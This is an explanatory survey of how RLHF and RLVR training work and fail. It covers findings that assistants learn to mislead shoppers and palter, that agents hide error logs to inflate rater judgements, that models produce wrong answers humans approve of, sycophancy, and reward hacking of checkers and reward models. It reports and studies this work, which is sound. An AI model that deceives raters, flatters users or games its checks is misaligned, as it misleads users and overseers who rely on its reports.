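| Training method | When the evaluator judged | Average rating | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Right after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

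With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell below 0, the score of a shopper who never bought anything. The evaluator was told to give low marks for misleading information but had no way to recognise it. PPO did more harm than DPO, probably because it keeps generating new answers and finding ones that score higher. In the restaurant and course tasks, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

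The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B, both trained with DPO. Participants rated the assistant after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
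| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer either one. Among people who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with true utility.

Training on shopping alone also changed the models' results on other tests. TrustLLM measures several aspects of trustworthiness, and HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise invented content.

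| Test | Llama 3 8B | After immediate feedback | After hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM, accuracy on hallucination tasks | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, answers that shift with the user's preferences (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| TrustLLM, refusals to reveal private data | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
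| HaluEval, summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Immediate feedback made most of these results worse. Some of the gains from hindsight feedback are tiny, including the two points on shifting answers.

The human study supports the main result, but people tested only the finished assistants, and the training feedback came from a language model. To check that model, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority in all ten. Ten scenarios are too few to establish a high rate of agreement, because a model that agreed 75% of the time would match the majority in all ten about 6% of the time. The assistants were also much smaller than those in wide use, and nobody spent real money. The setting made the problem unusually severe, since the evaluator could not check any claim and the outcome was clear at once. Most advice is easier to check, and its results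 take longer to appear and are less clear.

### Claims that stop following the facts

In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group examined what the assistants trained on immediate feedback had learned to say. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for whether it is true. The researchers created three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, one where the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted, one where it lacked the feature, and one where its listing didn't mention the feature. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B told the user that the product had the feature.

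| The assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

RLHF multiplied the odds of this claim by about 21 when the listing didn't mention the feature and by about 16 when the feature was absent.

The model could have become confused about the products, or it could have kept the information and stopped reporting it. To find out which, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the same facts and recorded the probability p that it gave to each statement. They compared this with y, which is 1 if the assistant asserted the statement to the user and 0 if it denied it. Their Bullshit Index is

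BI = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

The index is 0 when the claims follow the model's own probabilities exactly, or reverse them exactly as a consistent liar's would, and 1 when the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, and the researchers conclude that the model had mostly stopped reporting what it could still work out. Teaching the model more facts is therefore less likely to fix the failure.

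A model can also mislead people with true statements, such as by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. This is called paltering, and it became much more common in the shopping task after RLHF. With other kinds of misleading language held constant, paltering lowered a shopper's utility by an average of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards. On 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, the four kinds of misleading language that the study tracked rose by only 8% to 10%, so much of the damage was specific to the task the model had trained on. These categories are also hard to apply. People who labelled the same texts hardly agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.03 to 0.18), although the language model that did the main labelling matched the majority 70% to 90% of the time.

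### Raters who see only part of the work

A labeller can also misjudge finished work. When an assistant searches the web or runs commands on a computer, the labeller often sees only a summary. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a labeller who chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, but applies it to how good each attempt looks, given what the labeller can see and believes about the rest.

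In one example, an agent has to install the CUDA software and can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, and not trying 0. A hidden failure is worth −7, because the user will discover it later.

- Trying with normal logs is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5, which is the best the agent can do.
- Trying with errors hidden is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 7 = −0.5.

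After a hidden failure, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the agent had never tried. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that such a log follows a hidden failure, they value a hidden failure at −0.7 instead of −7. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 2.65, so RLHF trains the agent to hide them. To prevent this, the rater would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above 71%.

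An overly suspicious rater causes a different problem. In another example, the normal log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, so the rater assumes that the agent did nothing. The agent learns to print long logs that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the policy gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating it. They call the opposite failure deceptive inflation, where the policy appears better by making the rater overestimate it more.

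They prove that RLHF from partial observations leads to at least one of these failures whenever it misses the best policy. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, observations that depend on the state of the world without any randomness, and a truly best policy that does not also look best to the rater. It starts from an identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

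1. The policy that RLHF selects has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy, but a lower true value.
2. Its overestimate minus its underestimate must therefore be larger.
3. So either its overestimate is larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimate is smaller, which is overjustification.

The theorem applies to DPO as well, because the problem is in the comparisons. Knowing exactly what the raters believe can help. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, one of them by luck. In the CUDA example, even this knowledge may not be enough. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no comparison can show how much the rater would mind the suppression.

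### Wrong answers that people approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and answering questions had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

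The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team gave a reward of 1 to programs that passed the two easiest tests and 0 to the rest.

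| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after RLHF, but the share of correct answers barely changed. When the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, people judged answers less accurately than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort. The trained model invented more convincing quotations for wrong answers and contradicted itself less often. Its wrong programs were more tangled, and many passed every test that people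 tried. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the original model's program, which was also wrong but easier to read, passed 58.3%. People typically needed only one test to catch a program like the original model's.

The reading experiment has a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model received the passage. The policy received only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases was too little to answer the question. Training could hardly teach the policy to answer correctly, so it could raise the reward only by making the arguments sound better.

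Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time showing the whole passage to both the reward model and the policy. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the new model but cut the passage as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from seeing the whole passage.

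Wen and colleagues replied that the missing passage was intentional, because hurried raters can't read long documents either. This reasonably defends the reward model's limits, but it doesn't explain why the policy should answer questions about a passage it hasn't seen. The experiment still shows what RLHF teaches when the reward can't depend on the truth, but it is little evidence of how often that happens in ordinary training. The programming result is stronger evidence, although the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and nobody has repeated the experiment without the cuts. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true measure of correctness instead, the models improved and their mistakes misled people far less often. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

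### Rewarding agreement

Labellers can also prefer the answer that agrees with the user. Researchers had already found a source of sycophancy in preference data before the problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user questioned its answers. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

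They then took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset, and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers differed on 23 features. A logistic regression on these features predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. But each feature had only a small effect, changing the probability that an answer was preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, and labellers also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers against the reward model for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

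Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain the mixed result. Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree. With the optimal policy from earlier, the share changes by

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the answers that agree, m₀ is the same average over those that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose 20% of answers agree at the start and each scores 0.5 more than any correction. With β = 0.5, training raises the share to 40%, and with β = 0.1 to 97%. If corrections score 0.5 more instead, β = 0.5 lowers the share to 8%. When the starting policy almost never agrees with the false statement, p is close to 0 and there is little to amplify.

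For each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models to see how often the models favoured agreement. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and made corrections more common on the rest. The average reward model therefore favours the truth more often than not, but users whose questions fall in that 30% to 40% get worse answers as training continues.

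A few cases in which labellers strongly reject an agreeing answer can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts win rates into log-odds. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the mistake is dangerous. Labellers choose agreement more often than correction overall, but the average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.6) / 10 ≈ −0.1, so the fitted reward slightly favours correction.

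Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false statement. In the example with a gap of 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the gap and leaves agreement at its original 20%. Agreement is hard to detect reliably, though, because an answer can endorse a claim by what it leaves out. The researchers also suspect, but have not tested, that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may believe the false claim in the prompt. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that the rater's state while judging is another source of bias.

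Preference data can't fully explain sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. The habit of giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only been pretrained, but present in every later version. It seems to start with fine-tuning on written answers, which comes before any training on comparisons. When the user named an alternative answer, most of these models gave up answers they had held firmly as often as ones they had held loosely.

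Measurements of sycophancy are hard to compare. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways of measuring sycophancy and point out that current research doesn't check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Changing an answer after an objection can also be sensible if the user is likely to know better.

### When foresight is good enough

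A judgement made in advance works well when the labeller can check what matters. The clearest case is the reading experiment, which used a general reward model trained on ordinary preferences rather than outcomes. When the model saw only the argument, its scores did not indicate the truth, but when it could see the passage, training against it raised accuracy by 23 points. Giving labellers the source document, the full log or more time may therefore remove much of the problem without waiting for consequences.

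For some requests, the outcome is the reader's own reaction, such as finding a joke funny or a paragraph clear. Readers don't have to predict that reaction unless they are judging for somebody else.

Labellers can also correct for what they can't see if they know how the policy behaves. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between apparent and true value disappears when the labeller knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about its environment. In the television example, a shopper who knew that the assistant always claims 8K would ignore the claim and leave. Real labellers fall short of this ideal, and training keeps changing the policy they would need to know.

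### The cost of waiting

Outcomes depend on luck as well as on advice. Suppose good advice succeeds 60% of the time and poor advice 50%. If one person follows the good advice and another the poor advice, the good advice does better in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases, the poor advice does better in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, and the rest are ties. Each such comparison gives about 0.015 bits of information about which advice is better. A labeller who recognises the better advice 70% of the time gives 0.12 bits, about eight times as much, within minutes.

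This advantage disappears if the labellers' errors all favour the same kind of answer. When confident wording leads labellers to choose the poor advice 60% of the time, collecting more labels only makes the reward model more likely to score that advice higher. The effect of luck on outcomes, by contrast, averages out over many cases. Outcomes are therefore the better signal when the answer itself can mislead labellers, though immediate judgements are better when labellers are merely inconsistent.

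Real outcomes can take months, as with a course or a medical treatment, and collecting them means letting some people follow bad advice. Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes to avoid both problems. A simulated outcome is a prediction by a model that isn't shown the sales pitch, and its quality depends on that model. Utility after PPO was 0.12 when the 7-billion-parameter assistant also served as the world model, compared with 0.18 with the 70-billion-parameter model. Both are far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback. However, predicting the result of a purchase in a shop with known products is much easier than predicting the effects of career advice.

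An evaluator who sees how the user's choice turned out can still miss a better alternative. In one test, a user wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback told the user that only the $950 model qualified, and the user bought it. The simulated outcome confirmed that the racks were adjustable but didn't show that the user had paid $180 more than necessary, so the evaluator had no reason to object. Showing the evaluator the full table of models would have exposed the error. Outside a simulation, comparable information is often unavailable, because nobody knows how advice that a person didn't follow would have turned out.

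## Rewards from task outcomes

An outcome-grounded reward measures an answer's effects, so nobody has to predict whether the answer will work. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect AI systems to learn mainly from such rewards, which they call grounded. For example, an expert who rates a health assistant's advice after reading it is judging it before its effects are known. A grounded reward could instead combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity after following the advice.

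Silver and Sutton's main objection to prejudgement is that it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because a system can't discover strategies that its raters underrate. Suppose an unfamiliar method works 90% of the time and a familiar one 60%, but experts who read both proposals choose the familiar one 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the familiar method a reward about 1.4 higher (ln(0.8/0.2)), and training makes the better method rarer. If developers instead tried both methods and gave a reward of 1 for each success, the unfamiliar method would average 0.9 and the familiar one 0.6.

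That ceiling depends on what raters can recognise, and they can often recognise better work than they can produce. OpenAI's early summarisation models learned from human comparisons, and people preferred their summaries to human-written ones. Raters may also appreciate a strategy once somebody explains it. The argument is strongest where a good move looks bad until its results appear. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play.

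### People can report outcomes too

The distinction between prejudged and grounded rewards is about when the judgement happens. Who or what makes the judgement is a separate matter. Silver and Sutton's example is a cake:

| | Before anyone eats the cake | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A pastry chef reads the recipe and predicts how good it will be | A guest eats a slice and reports how it tasted |
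| A program | A reward model scores the recipe | A kitchen scale shows how much cake the guests left |

Human feedback can be grounded in outcomes, as it was when shoppers rated an assistant after learning whether their television had 8K. A guest's report of how a cake tastes is also grounded, although it is an opinion, because the taste results from the recipe. But the report covers only what the guest has experienced, not the effect of eating the cake every day. A reward model's score is a prejudgement, even though a machine produces it.

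RLVR trains on rewards that a program computes, and these rewards vary in how directly they depend on real outcomes. Running a program shows what it does, while comparing a model's answer with an answer key shows only that the model agrees with whoever wrote the key. Silver and Sutton warn that a model trained to match expert answers can inherit the experts' mistakes, just as one trained on answers from 300 years ago would have learned Newtonian physics. With an answer key, the model can still use any method that leads to the expected answer, including one its developers never thought of, but it isn't rewarded for a correct answer that the key's author didn't know.

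### One round of RLVR

1. The developers take a problem that has a checker.
2. The policy writes several attempts, typically 8 or 16.
3. The checker tests each attempt.
4. Each attempt gets a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
5. The training algorithm makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, uses the example of adding the prime numbers below 20. The model writes its reasoning and puts the final answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command. A text search finds the box, and the attempt earns a reward of 1 if the box contains 77. Training can go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on written answers goes over them once or twice. The model writes new attempts each time, so it isn't repeatedly copying the same text.

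Lambert was on the team that coined the name RLVR in 2024. The team first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but many checkable tasks have no single true answer. For example, thousands of different programs can pass the same tests.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

The value network that PPO usually needs is often as large as the policy, and it has a hard job when the only reward comes after thousands of tokens of reasoning. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its *DeepSeekMath* paper, does without it. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

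A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, A_i is its advantage, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Every token in attempt i gets the same advantage, A_i.

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

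| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, the policy learns nothing from the problem. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so the software adds a small constant to the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact advantages also depend on the group size and on how the software calculates the standard deviation. Dividing the squared deviations by 7 instead of 8, as statisticians do for samples, would give advantages of +1.62 and −0.54 in the example.

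Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all attempts have the same result. With the division, the successful attempts in a group with one pass get 66% as much total weight as those in a group with four passes. Without it, they would get 44%. Some researchers propose leaving the division out, but Lambert points out that this reduces the weight of hard problems with few correct attempts, which may be especially valuable.

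GRPO usually keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update. If the limit is 20%, raising the probability of a successful attempt by more than 20% brings no further benefit until the policy generates a new batch. Common versions also divide each attempt's update by the attempt's length, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000. This can encourage long wrong answers. A variant called Dr. GRPO corrects this bias.

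### Checkers and their errors

A checker can make mistakes in both directions.

| Checker | A wrong attempt can pass if | A right attempt can fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | A guess or faulty reasoning happens to give the right answer | The answer has an unexpected form, or the key is wrong |
| Unit tests | No test covers the bug | A test requires a detail that the task didn't mention |
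| Proof checker | The formal statement is easier than the intended theorem | A sound argument leaves out a step |
| Task environment | The check ignores damage elsewhere | A network error interrupts the attempt |

Answer matching works well for whole numbers but badly for complicated expressions, which have many equivalent forms. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) compared math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker, with OpenAI's o3 model, which judged whether two expressions were equivalent. In 168 cases where the two disagreed, o3 was right 94% of the time, according to human labels. This doesn't give either checker's overall error rate, because the sample excludes cases where they agreed.

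Multiple-choice questions have the opposite problem. If the policy guesses on a question with ten options, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 attempts passes. If exactly one passes, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +3.87. Models can also work backwards from the options. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, o3's score fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and the score of the open model Qwen3-235B fell from 69.3% to 55.6%.

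Unit tests check only the inputs that somebody chose. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the tests use the inputs 0, 1 and 10, for which the correct results are 0, 1 and 55. A function that handled 0 and 1 correctly but returned 55 for every larger input would pass. Lambert's own correct solution would need about 41 billion function calls for an input of 50, so a test with a time limit would reject it. That rejection would be a mistake if speed was not part of the task.

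Proof checkers are the most reliable source of outcome rewards because they verify every step. They can also check more proofs than any group of human graders could. According to Silver and Sutton, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a proof checker.

A task environment checks the state of a system after an agent has acted, for example whether a calendar contains the right appointment. The main difficulty can be how long the check takes. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for its R1 model because each evaluation took so long.

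Even a small error rate in the checker matters when a problem is hard. Suppose a policy solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and the checker passes 2% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of right ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 90 right and 198 wrong ones earn the reward, so 69% of the rewards go to wrong attempts. Training can still work if these wrong attempts have little in common, because a right attempt is 45 times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one. But if all 198 contain the same flaw and that flaw always passes, attempts with the flaw earn a reward of 1 every time, while right attempts earn 0.9 on average. Training then favours the flaw, and the policy learns to game the checker.

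Developers can use a language model to check answers when rules are too rigid. This brings back a learned judge, but comparing an answer with a known solution is much easier than judging the answer without one.

### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was among the first models trained this way on a large scale. The method became widely used after DeepSeek released R1's weights and a description of its training in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first trained a version called R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, without fine-tuning on written solutions. A short template told the model to reason first and then answer. The model earned one reward for a correct result and another, with equal weight, for marking where its reasoning began and ended. The team avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because policies had learned to exploit them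 in large training runs.

Each step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, so the full run of 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Rewards based on comparisons can penalise this checking for its length, but R1-Zero's reward didn't depend on length. Part of the improvement came from doubling the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both accuracy and length jumped.

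R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues added four training stages to make a more usable model, and their results allow an unusually direct comparison of the two kinds of reward. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use language models to estimate which answers people would prefer.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
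| Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning and general tasks | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with rule-based and preference rewards | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Training on reasoning tasks raised the mathematics score by 15 points and barely changed the preference scores. The last stage, which added preference rewards, raised the preference scores but barely changed the mathematics score. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because DeepSeek's V3 model labelled the 66,000 preference pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the reward resembled the test.

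The team used preference rewards in only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for all of its 10,400 steps. The team describes large-scale reinforcement learning as an open problem for tasks such as writing, where no reliable checker exists.

Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025. Work in 2026 has extended RLVR to answers that simple rules can't check. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote 248,000 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, matrices, sets and similar objects, and trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on them, using a language model to check the answers. The models' scores rose by 7 to 18 points on a new benchmark of such problems, and by 12 to 25 points on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, although the training set had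 no multiple-choice questions. Three of the four models had only been pretrained, so some of their gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. But they also did better than several models that other teams had trained from the same starting points.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. When the reward is 1 or 0, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). If the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and β = 0.1, the optimal policy solves it 96% of the time. Multiplying odds of zero still gives zero, so the optimal policy never solves a problem that the reference model has no chance of solving. In theory, then, RLVR with a weak KL penalty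 produces a policy that almost always solves every training problem the reference model could ever solve, and no others. Real training can differ because it sees only a limited number of attempts, and changes made for one problem affect all the rest.

To measure this, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n recorded attempts were correct, the standard estimate is

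pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 99.4%.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

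Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). In one experiment, they trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
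|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, training mostly improved performance on the training problems. Pass@1 rose by 16 points on those problems but by only 3 on new ones, and pass@256 on new problems fell by 4.

Five other algorithms gave similar results. One of them, DAPO, leaves out groups in which every attempt gets the same reward and keeps sampling until it has enough groups with mixed rewards. This took three to six times as many attempts per batch. DAPO had the highest pass@1 on the training problems, but its pass@256 on new problems was the lowest of the six.

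Most of the problems solved after training were ones the original model could already solve. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in up to 1,024 attempts. A version trained with RLVR solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the original model had not solved.

The original model could have guessed some of its correct answers in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had correct reasoning. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass every test.

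They also argue that the trained model's solutions were already likely under the original model, because the original model gave their text low perplexity, the usual measure of average surprise. This evidence is weaker because it comes from two problems and an average over all tokens can hide a few decisive choices. If a solution of 1,000 tokens depends on three tokens to which the original model gives a probability of 1% each, those three make the solution a million times less likely than if they were certain, but raise perplexity by only 1.4%.

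Distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model trained partly through RLVR, did raise the whole pass@k curve. This shows that the smaller model could learn new methods from text, but it doesn't show where the teacher's methods came from.

### What counts as an ability

Pass@256 measures what a model might do if someone could pick out its correct attempts. A proof checker makes that easy. But a model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who gets one answer and can't check it, and training it to succeed half the time practically gives it a new ability. The cut-off at 256 is also arbitrary, since random typing would eventually produce any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the original models succeed within a practical number of attempts.

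Making a model more reliable on short tasks can also let it complete long tasks that it almost never completed before. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 30% of the time, it completes the task about 6 times in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the model completes the task in 11% of attempts. Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, then rises from almost 0 to almost 100%, although the model could already do each step some of the time. This assumes that the improvement on single steps carries over to the longer task.

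Guo and colleagues attribute R1's success to potential that the pretrained model already had, which partly agrees with Yue and colleagues. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say that the pretrained model could already produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning picked out the good ones.

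### Longer training and a little teaching

Yue and colleagues' 450 steps produced about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero's run. Other researchers report that longer, carefully controlled training does extend the range of problems a model can solve, but simply continuing a run may not be enough. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending one run caused a sharp drop in programming scores. In other cases, progress stalled while the KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply. The researchers restored progress by replacing the reference model with the current policy and resetting the optimiser.

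Replacing the reference model also lets the policy move further from the original model under the same KL penalty. With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by at most 7.4 relative to the reference model. One replacement allows another factor of 7.4, for a total of 55. Guo and colleagues replaced R1-Zero's reference model every 400 steps, so the penalty was measured against the original model only for the first 400 steps. The policy still has to find a correct answer before training can reinforce it, but each round starts from a model that makes different attempts.

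A teacher can supply correct solutions to problems that a model rarely or never solves. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a model make 256 attempts at each training problem to find these problems. They chose 20 near the edge of its ability, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then used ordinary GRPO on a wider set. They repeated this twice, starting with new attempts each time. Across five models, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with RLVR alone.

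The result for RLVR alone and the need for a teacher both support Yue and colleagues' conclusion. But 20 worked solutions per round are far fewer than distillation normally uses, so much of the limit seems to come from a shortage of successful attempts, which developers can address.

### Gains from rewards that ignore the answer

Some of the improvement attributed to RLVR may have little to do with correct answers. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-Math models to solve math problems with rewards for the format and length of their solutions, without using the correct answers. In other 2025 experiments, models in the same family improved even with random rewards, a finding known as "spurious rewards".

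Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gains must come from something else. Pretrained models often ramble or fail to put the answer where the checker looks for it, and a model that learns to avoid this will score higher without knowing any more mathematics. Yue and colleagues tested their pretrained models without worked examples in the prompt and found that the output was often badly formatted or nonsensical, so part of the rise in pass@1 in their experiments may come from better formatting. The update rule can also reinforce whatever the model already does most often, which helps if that behavior tends to produce correct answers.

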